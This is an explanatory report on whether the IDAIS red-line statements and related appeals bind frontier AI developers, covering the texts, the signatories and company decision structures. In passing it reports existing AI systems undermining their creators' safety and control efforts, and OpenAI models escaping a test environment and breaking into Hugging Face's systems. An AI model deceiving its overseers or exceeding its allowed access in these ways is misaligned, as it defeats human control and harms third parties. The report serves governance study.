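# Do scientists' AI red-line statements bind the companies building frontier models?

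## What the red-line statements say and what it would take to bind a company

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings of scientists from China and Western countries about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The group has met five times: near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. Each meeting produced a consensus statement, which the participants signed in a personal capacity. The Beijing statement lists five "red lines". A red line is something an AI system must never be able to do, must never do, or must never be used for.

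For a red line to hold, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would have to keep to it. No company has signed a statement, and only a few company researchers and executives have signed as individuals. The statements have no legal force, but they could still change what companies do through laws, company policies or pressure. How likely that is depends partly on what the signers asked for and whom they asked.

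### Who convenes the dialogues and how a text comes about

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They and their guests met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They released their text on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

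The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now runs the series. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it began as a project inside FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, lists grants to it of $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 in its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The series is not entirely separate from developers, because each meeting also has local partners, and one of those in Shanghai was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models.

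The meetings follow a similar pattern. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation and agreed on their text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice, policymakers joined on the second day, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Shanghai group presented its statement to officials and technology executives, and the London group drafted and signed its statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). So apart from the few who signed, company heads were shown a finished text. The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting mentions enthusiasm among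 the officials but no commitment by any company.

### Oxford and Beijing: from the idea of a red line to a list

At Oxford, nineteen people signed a text that called for red lines without naming any. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their recommendation in English and Chinese. It calls for immediately shutting down any system that crosses a line, along with every copy, and for governments to maintain the ability to do this. Developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. In the stricter Chinese version, developers "must" show this to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licensing system.

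Two of the conveners went further in their own remarks than the statement did. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before both training and deployment, whereas the statement asks for proof only once training is under way. Russell said that developers who could not show safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

The list came five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text. In close paraphrase:

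1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
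4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
5. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signers called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it.

The wording on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbids an ability. A company whose model could run a damaging cyberattack unaided has crossed the line, even if the model has strong safeguards and has never attacked anyone. To comply, the company would have to avoid training such a model or train the ability out of it. The wording on power seeking covers only what a model does. When the World Economic Forum (2025) took up the idea and cited the Beijing statement as a precursor, most of its examples were also actions, such as unauthorised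 self-replication and breaking into computer systems. A ban on actions is easier for a developer to meet, because filters and monitoring can prevent an action without removing the ability behind it.

Much also depends on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", which the Beijing text gives no way to measure. The signers knew this and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross one. Until someone supplies a measure, a company can keep itself within most of the lines by choosing how to read these words. For example, a developer whose models write the code and run the experiments for their successors stays within the self-improvement line so long as staff approve and take some part, and the text sets no minimum for how much those staff must do or understand.

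The Beijing statement puts few duties on companies. The grammatical subject of each of its five red lines is an AI system, so the lines don't require any person or institution to act. The statement then says that "we" should introduce registration of models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, which only governments can do. It also says that domestic regulators should adopt globally aligned requirements, and that countries should have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their rules meet the common standard. That sanction would fall on a state first and on its companies through the state. Only two sentences give developers something to do. The first places the burden of proof on them to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs,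 but it doesn't specify who would judge the evidence. The second says that developers and government funders should each put at least a third of their AI research budget into safety. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classes the statement as applying mainly to government, which is consistent with this wording.

### Venice, Shanghai and London: who checks, and what follows

At its Venice meeting, IDAIS specified who should judge whether developers comply. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that nothing they build or release will cross red lines like those listed in Beijing.

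The signers described a procedure for this. Experts first set early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing, but for a model above them the developer submits a safety case, which the signers defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They wanted more than tests because testing gives only a coarse picture of a model. Outside auditors check the claims, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks safely shut the model down if someone runs it in conditions its safety case did not cover.

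The statement uses weaker verbs for the steps that would constrain developers more. Developers "must" demonstrate safety to the authorities, states "should" mandate regular testing and independent audits, and states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. Of these steps, expert approval would most clearly let an outsider halt a training run, but the signers left it optional.

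The Venice signers also presented their red-line scheme as building on a "patchwork of voluntary commitments", which by then included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had made at the AI Seoul Summit four months earlier. They suggested that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like the duty that doctors and lawyers have. An engineer with such a duty would have legal grounds to refuse an instruction, which a signature on a scientists' letter does not provide.

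The Shanghai statement focused on deception. Earlier statements had treated the gravest risks mostly as future ones, but the Shanghai signers wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) highlighted this shift and judged that much of the rest of the statement echoed earlier ones. Concordia is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive was among the signers. The Beijing red line on deception concerns systems that can consistently mislead their creators, so the Shanghai finding comes close to that line but does not settle whether any system has crossed it.

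The Shanghai signers asked for three things. The first was mandatory safety assurance from developers, with evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after deployment. The second was research into systems that are safe by design. The third, which was new, was "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. "Verifiable" means that someone outside the company, and perhaps outside the country, can check whether a system has stayed within the line. The Venice signers had already called for research into ways for states to check developers' claims. The Shanghai signers wanted the lines themselves to be checkable, which is a reason to avoid wording such as "unduly" that is hard to check.

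The London statement is narrower and more practical. It deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse by people outside governments. It doesn't use the phrase "red line", and it mentions loss of control over AI systems only near the end, as a future danger. The signers expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English.

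The series' most specific demand about release concerns cyber capability. Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and a delay in release, and should fix them through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay, which need not be permanent, gives time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses. It matters most for open weights, model files that anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. A delay is milder than Oxford's immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, and a company could carry it out on an ordinary launch schedule.

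"Legal compact" could mean a treaty, a statute or a contract between a government and a company, and the Chinese term, literally "legal contract", does not resolve the ambiguity. Developers know their models best, which is a reason to set thresholds jointly with them, but they would then help write the limits on their own products. The signers were warier in the part on biology, where they wanted authorities to have early access to risky systems so that developers would not make weighty judgements alone.

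The London statement also has the most instructions that a company could follow without waiting for a law. It calls on developers to give vetted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, verify the identity of users of the most dangerous ones, and strengthen the training that makes models refuse harmful biological requests. For open-weight models, its main proposal is to filter hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data, though the signers conceded that this is not a lasting solution by itself.

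### The Global Call and its deadline

A much wider group took up the phrase on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its first signatories were 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, organised the call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's Berkeley research group, which had also been a partner of the Oxford meeting.

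The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree "by the end of 2026" on red lines for AI that are operational and have robust enforcement mechanisms. It cites a warning from many experts, including some at the forefront of development, that meaningful human control over AI will become increasingly difficult in the coming years, and urges governments to act decisively before the chance to intervene has gone. According to the Call, an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines is necessary to prevent universally unacceptable risks. The lines, it says, should build on and enforce existing global frameworks and "voluntary corporate commitments", so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to shared thresholds.

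All the demands in that passage are directed at governments. It mentions companies as parties that an agreement would hold accountable and whose promises it would make enforceable. The signers suggested possible red lines, including bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people, but left the choice to negotiators. That made the text easier to sign, but it also means that a company could not comply with the Call today even if it wanted to, because there is no agreed list of red lines.

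A year later, CeSIA and The Future Society, now joined by AI Safety Connect, asked for something more definite. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. This request is close to the first item on the Beijing list and is again addressed to governments.

### What it means to bind a company

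A statement binds a company if it changes, or can reliably change, the company's decision to train, use or release a model. A consensus statement can do this only through some other mechanism. An initiative of scientists has no power to legislate, even though AGORA records the IDAIS text from Beijing as "enacted" by a multinational initiative.

Most of the texts envisage legal duties for companies. A company has a legal duty when a regulator or court can stop a release, demand evidence or impose a penalty. Registration of training runs, safety cases submitted to an authority and London's compact would all work this way. The duty is only as strong as the authority's access to the model and its willingness to act against a firm that its own government may regard as a national asset.

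A company can also write a rule for itself. Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which name the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Such a rule can be more precise than a statute and take effect sooner. But the company usually runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rule. The rule binds the company to the extent that the people who want to launch a model cannot change it on their own.

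People can pressure a company without having a rule to enforce. Employees can object, resign or speak publicly, and customers, investors, journalists and fellow scientists can make a decision more damaging to the company. Officials can ask for a delay that they have no power to order. Signatures by individuals work mainly through such pressure, and their effect is hard to trace because companies seldom announce that they gave in.

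The decision in question may be any of four:

- Starting or continuing a training run. The Oxford text asks for proof of safety during the training of the most advanced models, Beijing wants large runs registered, and Venice lets states require expert approval before training goes on. London's data filtering belongs here as well, because a developer has to do it before training, long before any decision about release.
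- Using a model inside the company, for example to write software or run the experiments that lead to the next model. The statements have least to say about this. Most of their checks come before deployment, and London's delay concerns wider availability. The Beijing line on self-improvement does reach internal use, as does the 2026 appeal against recursive self-improvement.
- Hosted release, in which the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access. It can still monitor users, restrict them or withdraw the model, so a mistake is partly reversible.
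- Releasing the weights. After this the company controls nothing. Oxford's demand to shut down a system and all its copies would be impossible to meet for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, which leaves the moment before release as the last point at which a red line could have any effect.

A statement has bound a company at one of these points if it led to a different decision than commercial interest, an existing policy or a government order would have produced. Suppose a company that has published the weights of all its earlier models withholds those of its next one, and its chief scientist has signed a red-line statement. The signature may be the reason, but the company may instead have found that selling access is more profitable, applied a rule it wrote years earlier, or responded to pressure from a ministry. The case that the signature mattered is strong if the decision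 cost the company money, people who took part in it cite the red line as their reason, and rivals in the same position, but without the commitment, published their weights.

Two of these rival explanations, government orders and commercial interest, can themselves be effects of the statements. The signers wanted governments to act, so when a company is following a government order, the question is whether the government would have issued the same order without the signers. Norms also often work by changing what is profitable. If large customers refuse to buy from a developer that ignores the red lines, keeping to them becomes profitable, and a test that excluded every profitable decision would miss a real effect. Such a case counts as pressure, provided there is evidence that the customers cared about the red lines in particular and not just about safety in general.

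A rule can also bind a company before any model has triggered it. There is no changed decision to examine in that case, so the evidence is who can amend the rule, how much notice they must give, and what they did with the rule as their models approached the threshold. Adopted wording is weaker evidence, because if a company's policy repeats a phrase from the Beijing list, someone there has probably read the list, but the company may still release the same models on the same dates.

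The evidence will always be uneven across the four decisions. Releases are public, and delays often are too. But when a company decides not to start a training run, or a manager refuses an internal use, there is almost no trace outside the company. A lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that red lines haven't changed releases than that they haven't changed training.

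## Who from the AI companies has signed

Five people from companies that build large general-purpose models appear on the published signatory lists for the first four IDAIS meetings. One of them signed twice, so they account for six of just over a hundred signatures. Many more company staff have signed other public statements on AI risk, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed one of these.

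The table below compares the lists that IDAIS publishes with those of three other statements. The earliest is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Global Call followed in September 2025, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists its signers as of May 2026. The Superintelligence Statement, from October 2025, asks for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that building such AI would be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind that statement, counted the signers who work at eight companies.

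"Staff" here means people whose entry lists a current post at a developer, or who signed as its founder. The country is where the developer has its headquarters. Zhipu began using the name Z.ai abroad in 2025. For the 2023 statement and the Global Call, the last three columns give only examples.

| Statement | Staff of frontier developers | Advisers, directors and investors | Former staff | Smaller firms |
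|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Dozens, including chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI, US), Dario Amodei (Anthropic, US) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind, UK) | Adam D'Angelo (director, OpenAI) | Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu) | Emad Mostaque (chief executive, Stability AI) |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | None listed | None listed | Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu) | None listed |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | 2: Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu, China); Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance, China) | Edward Tian (investor, China Broadband Capital) | Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu) | Tian Tian (chief executive, RealAI) |
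| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | 2: Tang Jie (chief scientist, Zhipu, China); Sam Bowman (member of technical staff, Anthropic, US) | None listed | Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu), on one of two lists | None listed |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | 2: Sam Bowman (member of technical staff, Anthropic, US); Zhu Yibo (co-founder, StepFun, China) | Dan Hendrycks (adviser, xAI) | Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu) | Tian Tian (chief executive, RealAI) |
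| IDAIS London, April 2026 | No list known | No list known | No list known | No list known |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Google DeepMind (UK) 18, including Ian Goodfellow (principal scientist); Anthropic (US) 9, including Jason Clinton (chief information security officer); OpenAI (US) 6, including Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist) and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founder); Microsoft (US) 3; Meta (US) 1; Z.ai (China) 1, its founder Tang Jie | Dan Hendrycks (adviser, xAI) | Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI); Ya-Qin Zhang (Baidu) | Connor Leahy (chief executive, Conjecture) |
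| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Anthropic (US) 6, Google DeepMind (UK) 5, OpenAI (US) 4, none from the leadership; Zhang Peng (chief executive, Z.ai, China) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

### The IDAIS signatories

Two people from companies signed the Beijing text, which lists the five red lines, and both came from Chinese firms. Zhang Peng runs Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University and builds the GLM family of models. Li Hang headed research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Six months later in Venice, the signers included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, where the signers also included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that trains its own large models.

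No list of the London signers has been found. Tsinghua AIR names the four conveners among the people who met in London, and none of the four works for an AI developer.

Even the count of five depends on a broad definition of "frontier". Zhipu and StepFun are best known for open-weight models, which trail the leading closed models by 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). If only the developers of the strongest models count, Bowman is the only employee of a frontier developer on any of the four lists.

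His rank is hard to judge from the list because Anthropic and OpenAI give the title "member of technical staff" to people of very different seniority. Two of the five signers hold university posts as well as company ones, Bowman at New York University and Tang as a professor at Tsinghua. That probably made it easier for them to sign in a personal capacity than it would be for someone whose only job is at the company.

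The count leaves out two Chinese laboratories that train models because they are not companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the local partner for the Beijing meeting, and its founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed there. Two research scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice and two in Shanghai. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, so others who did not sign may also have been invited. IDAIS does not explain why his name is missing.

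Two of the Shanghai signers, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, may have more influence on Chinese companies than a researcher at any single firm. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and both chair working groups in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which Chinese companies made safety pledges in December 2024.

The lists don't reliably show where people worked when they signed. The Beijing entry for Geoffrey Hinton, from March 2024, calls him a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize that October, so IDAIS must have updated the entries later. Company ties can also be missing. Roger Grosse signed the Oxford statement as a University of Toronto professor, but the 2023 extinction-risk list gives his affiliations as Toronto and Anthropic. If he still had the Anthropic post in October 2023, someone from a Western company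 did sign the Oxford statement after all. The lists also disagree about Ya-Qin Zhang. IDAIS marks him as a Venice signatory on a page hosted by FAR.AI, but his name is not printed under the Venice statement.

### The Global Call, superintelligence and extinction risk

More senior people from American companies have signed the Global Call than the IDAIS texts. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Zaremba co-founded the company, and Clinton is responsible for security at Anthropic. Goodfellow, at Google DeepMind, invented generative adversarial networks, an early method for producing realistic images. Another fourteen signers work elsewhere in Google, including Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell.

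Some of the less senior signers work on safety. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests alignment methods, and four Google DeepMind signers mention safety, alignment or AI oversight in their entries. Software engineers and a product manager also signed, so concern about red lines is not limited to the safety teams.

Microsoft's three signers are a data scientist, a design manager and the researcher Kate Crawford. Meta's only signer is a software engineer. The list has no current employee of xAI, Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance. Its only links to xAI and Baidu are Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who left Baidu years ago. Counting either man as a company signer would be misleading.

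No company has signed an IDAIS statement, but Z.ai has signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as a company. It is the only frontier developer among the more than ninety organisations that signed, most of which are non-profits. Signing commits Z.ai to very little in practice, because the Call's demands are directed at governments.

Fewer people from the same American and British companies signed the Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute counted fifteen at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, compared with thirty-three for the Global Call. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the two counts were probably made months apart and people could keep signing. The difference in seniority matters more. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's security chief signed the Global Call, but no one from the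 leadership of any of the three companies signed the Superintelligence Statement. The only chief executive in the Institute's count is Zhang Peng.

Company leaders did sign the 2023 statement, which says that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did many of the people directly below them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Anthropic's president, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed.

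The sentence sets no limit on any system and no duty for any company, so a company could endorse it and still train its next model without contradicting itself. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted a short text to open up discussion and show how many experts took the gravest risks seriously. It achieved that, but the signatures don't show what the executives would agree to stop doing.

### Does seniority fall as the demand becomes more specific?

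At the three American and British developers, the signers were generally less senior when a statement set more specific limits. The chief executives signed the statement that set no limit. The highest-ranking signers of the Global Call, which urges limits without specifying them, were a chief scientist, a co-founder and a security chief. None of the companies' leaders signed the Superintelligence Statement, which names a kind of system that nobody should build yet. Nobody from the three companies signed the Beijing red lines, the most detailed of these demands, though Bowman later signed the Venice and Shanghai texts.

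This is weak evidence of a general rule. There are only a few statements to compare, and the public debate about AI changed considerably between 2023 and 2025. IDAIS is also a small series of meetings, so its lists of signers depend on who attended. The most useful comparison is between the Global Call and the Superintelligence Statement, which came out a month apart and both accepted signatures from people who had attended no meeting. The most senior company signers of the milder text did not sign the harsher one. But this comparison depends on the choices of a handful of people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

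Executives may be put off less by how specific a statement is than by how much their own company would have to give up. The Superintelligence Statement is much shorter than the Beijing text and doesn't mention cyberattacks or self-replication, but its demand would require OpenAI and Meta to give up a goal they have openly said they are working towards. An executive there could more easily accept a detailed rule that the company already follows than a one-line ban on its main goal. So signers seem to be less senior when a statement demands more of their own company, and detail matters mostly because it makes the demand harder to avoid.

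In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security as companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They promised shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The text sets no common risk limits or deadlines, and CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call, complained that it is too weak.

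A month later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for responsible development. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, whose country house hosted the first IDAIS meeting, drafted the text, and negotiations took about two months. This suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that companies may sign documents they helped negotiate and avoid those given to them in final form, whatever the content. The two explanations are hard to separate because a negotiated text is also likely to require fewer concessions from the companies.

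Zhipu is an exception. Its chief executive signed both the Beijing red lines and the Superintelligence Statement, its chief scientist signed at Venice and then signed the Global Call, and the company itself joined the Call. StepFun is also an exception, but only because one co-founder signed. Among the better-known signatories of the 2023 statement, the staff of Chinese companies are a research director at SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance. In China, more senior company staff seem to have signed the more demanding texts.

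This is too little evidence to support a claim about Chinese companies in general. ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, but no one from ByteDance appears on the Venice or Shanghai lists or on the Global Call. No one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used Chinese models, signed the Superintelligence Statement or any red-line text with a known list of signers. Two of the four IDAIS conveners are at Tsinghua, where Zhipu began and Tang teaches. Personal acquaintance may explain why Zhipu's leaders attended, but not why Zhang Peng also signed an American non-profit's call for a ban on superintelligence.

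A company behind the frontier also has less to lose from a limit that would stop the leaders first. That may have attracted Zhipu, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also trailed the American leaders, did not sign. The simplest explanation is that Zhang and Tang believe what they signed. Their signatures alone are poor evidence of that, because a start-up also gains attention and international standing from appearing next to Turing Award winners. Zhipu's later actions with its own models are better evidence.

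### Other contacts between the scientists and the companies

The scientists have briefed more executives than have signed their statements. Chief executives attended a briefing on the second day in Beijing, but *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names only one of them, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. IDAIS names none of the Chinese technology executives who attended the Shanghai briefing. The organisers' accounts of the Oxford and Venice meetings describe no similar session with executives of American developers.

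These briefings brought the texts to people who could delay a release. Lee's name is not on the Beijing list, but that does not mean he refused, since nobody may have asked the executives to sign.

Researchers from a wider range of companies have taken part in a separate series of meetings in Singapore, which produces lists of research priorities. The first meeting, in April 2025, led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and assessing the risk of losing control of a system. A second meeting followed in May 2026, and its report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

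Two researchers from Anthropic contributed to the 2026 report, as did one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. RealAI's chief executive also contributed. The steering committee includes all four IDAIS conveners and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading American developers founded. As with the IDAIS statements, everyone took part in an individual capacity.

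So the conveners can get company researchers to join an international project and appear on a published list of names. The companies are largely different, though. Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group have no one on the IDAIS lists, while Zhipu and StepFun, which do, have no one among the Singapore contributors. The texts differ mainly in what they ask for. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore text as a consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", and it makes no one responsible for stopping a model.

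The two agendas overlap. One of the Singapore priorities is research into "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" from biological and chemical misuse, and the Beijing red line on weapons would need something close to this before anyone could apply it. The report also says that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Researchers at Alibaba and Meta can evidently be named in a document that says this. But contributing to a technical report is a smaller step than endorsing a political demand, and the same researchers have not signed a text saying which models must not exist.

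### Why a name may be missing

Some people are missing from the IDAIS lists because nobody invited them. The meetings are small, with 19 to 32 signers at each of the first four, and IDAIS does not publish whom it invited. An American executive's absence from the Beijing list is therefore almost no evidence of that person's views.

The Global Call, by contrast, has a form on its website for individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and the organisers review each entry before they publish it. By May 2026, eight months after the launch, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not joined, although people who work for them had. The head of any frontier developer would qualify, so the lack of an invitation is not a good explanation for these three leaders' absence.

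Company rules could be one reason for a company's absence. A firm may require staff to get permission before they make public statements, or forbid them to use its name. Thirty-three people signed the Global Call with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind named in their entry, so either those companies had no blanket ban of this kind or their staff ignored it. xAI or DeepSeek could still have one. Neither company has anyone on the 2026 Singapore list either, which suggests that their absence reflects a general distance from such projects more than a dislike of red lines. However, two co-founders of xAI are on the 2023 extinction-risk list.

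Some employees may agree with a limit but not want their name on it. Of the 1,134 people who had signed a staff statement on the pace of AI development by 28 July 2026, 267 signed anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 500 of the signers worked at Anthropic, where nine people had signed the Global Call. The gap shows that a short list of names from a company can't be read as a count of everyone there who favours limits. It doesn't measure hidden support for red lines, because the two texts make different demands.

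Legal advice is a more plausible reason for not signing among executives than among engineers. When a chief executive signs in a personal capacity, the public and the courts may still treat the statement as the company's position. If it says that no AI should be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack alone, and the company's model then does so, the statement could be quoted in a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. A careful lawyer would advise against signing. This explanation overlaps with reluctance, since the lawyer's objection is that the signature might one day restrict the company.

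Executives may also disagree with the text. Someone can take extinction risk seriously and still think that a ban on superintelligence is unenforceable, or that a company's own safety rules work better than an international agreement. The lists do not show whether an executive who is missing from them holds such a view or agrees with the red lines but fears losing ground to competitors. They also do not record refusals, reasons, or whether an employer approved a signature or only tolerated it.

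The three American and British chief executives most likely didn't sign the later statements because they were reluctant in some way. They had already signed a statement on AI risk beside the same scientists, and the later texts were open to them but differed mainly in what they asked for. For the others who didn't sign, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations.

The signers also differ in how much influence they have over their companies' models. Zhang Peng heads his company and could hold back a release on his own authority, or at least try to. Pachocki has a large say in what OpenAI trains. Most of the other signers are researchers and engineers, who would have to persuade a manager or refuse to do the work.

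## What staff who endorse limits can change inside a company

Signing a statement personally doesn't change an employment contract or oblige anyone to refuse a task, and the employer can truthfully say that the text is not company policy. The signer does risk their reputation, because a researcher who has publicly called for a limit looks inconsistent if they later help to break it. But that risk depends on how definite the limit is. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's pretraining, which produces the base models behind Claude. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a staff statement about slowing AI development. He could keep his job without contradicting himself because the statement set no limit on what Anthropic trains.

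### Who can stop a training run or a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides what to do about a model that may be dangerous. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The board can reverse the decision, and since September 2024 its Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

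The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead with a model near a threshold. If they wanted to go ahead, they had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors, but they did not need either body's consent.

Google DeepMind has less independence because Google owns it and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the parent company. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for models that reach a warning level go to internal councils at DeepMind or Google, but the document doesn't specify which council makes the final decision. All three companies revise these rules often.

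People who have endorsed limits hold posts at several levels of these chains. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is close to the top but below the chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement, as did Jared Kaplan, who became the company's responsible scaling officer in October 2024. If Kaplan still held that post, both people who could stop a model under the policy had signed.

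A security chief can report that the company cannot yet protect a model from theft, which matters if company rules require that protection before further training. Jason Clinton, who signed the Global Call as Anthropic's security chief, appears on the July list as deputy chief information security officer. Most signers hold less senior positions, where they run the tests and write the reports that others use to make decisions, but have no vote under the rules.

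### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reprints the text. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

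Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signers on the copy of the list akrolsmir made that day gave an employer but no name. The shares of staff in the table are Andrew Trask's estimates, reprinted by thezvi. They are rough because he divided slightly later signer counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About 10% | Dario Amodei (chief executive); co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
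| OpenAI | 330 | About 3% | Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist); Mark Chen (chief research officer) |
| Google | 191 | About 2% of Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon (chief strategy officer, Google DeepMind); Anca Dragan (vice-president, AI safety and alignment) |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist, Meta AI); Dawn Song (vice-president, AI research) |

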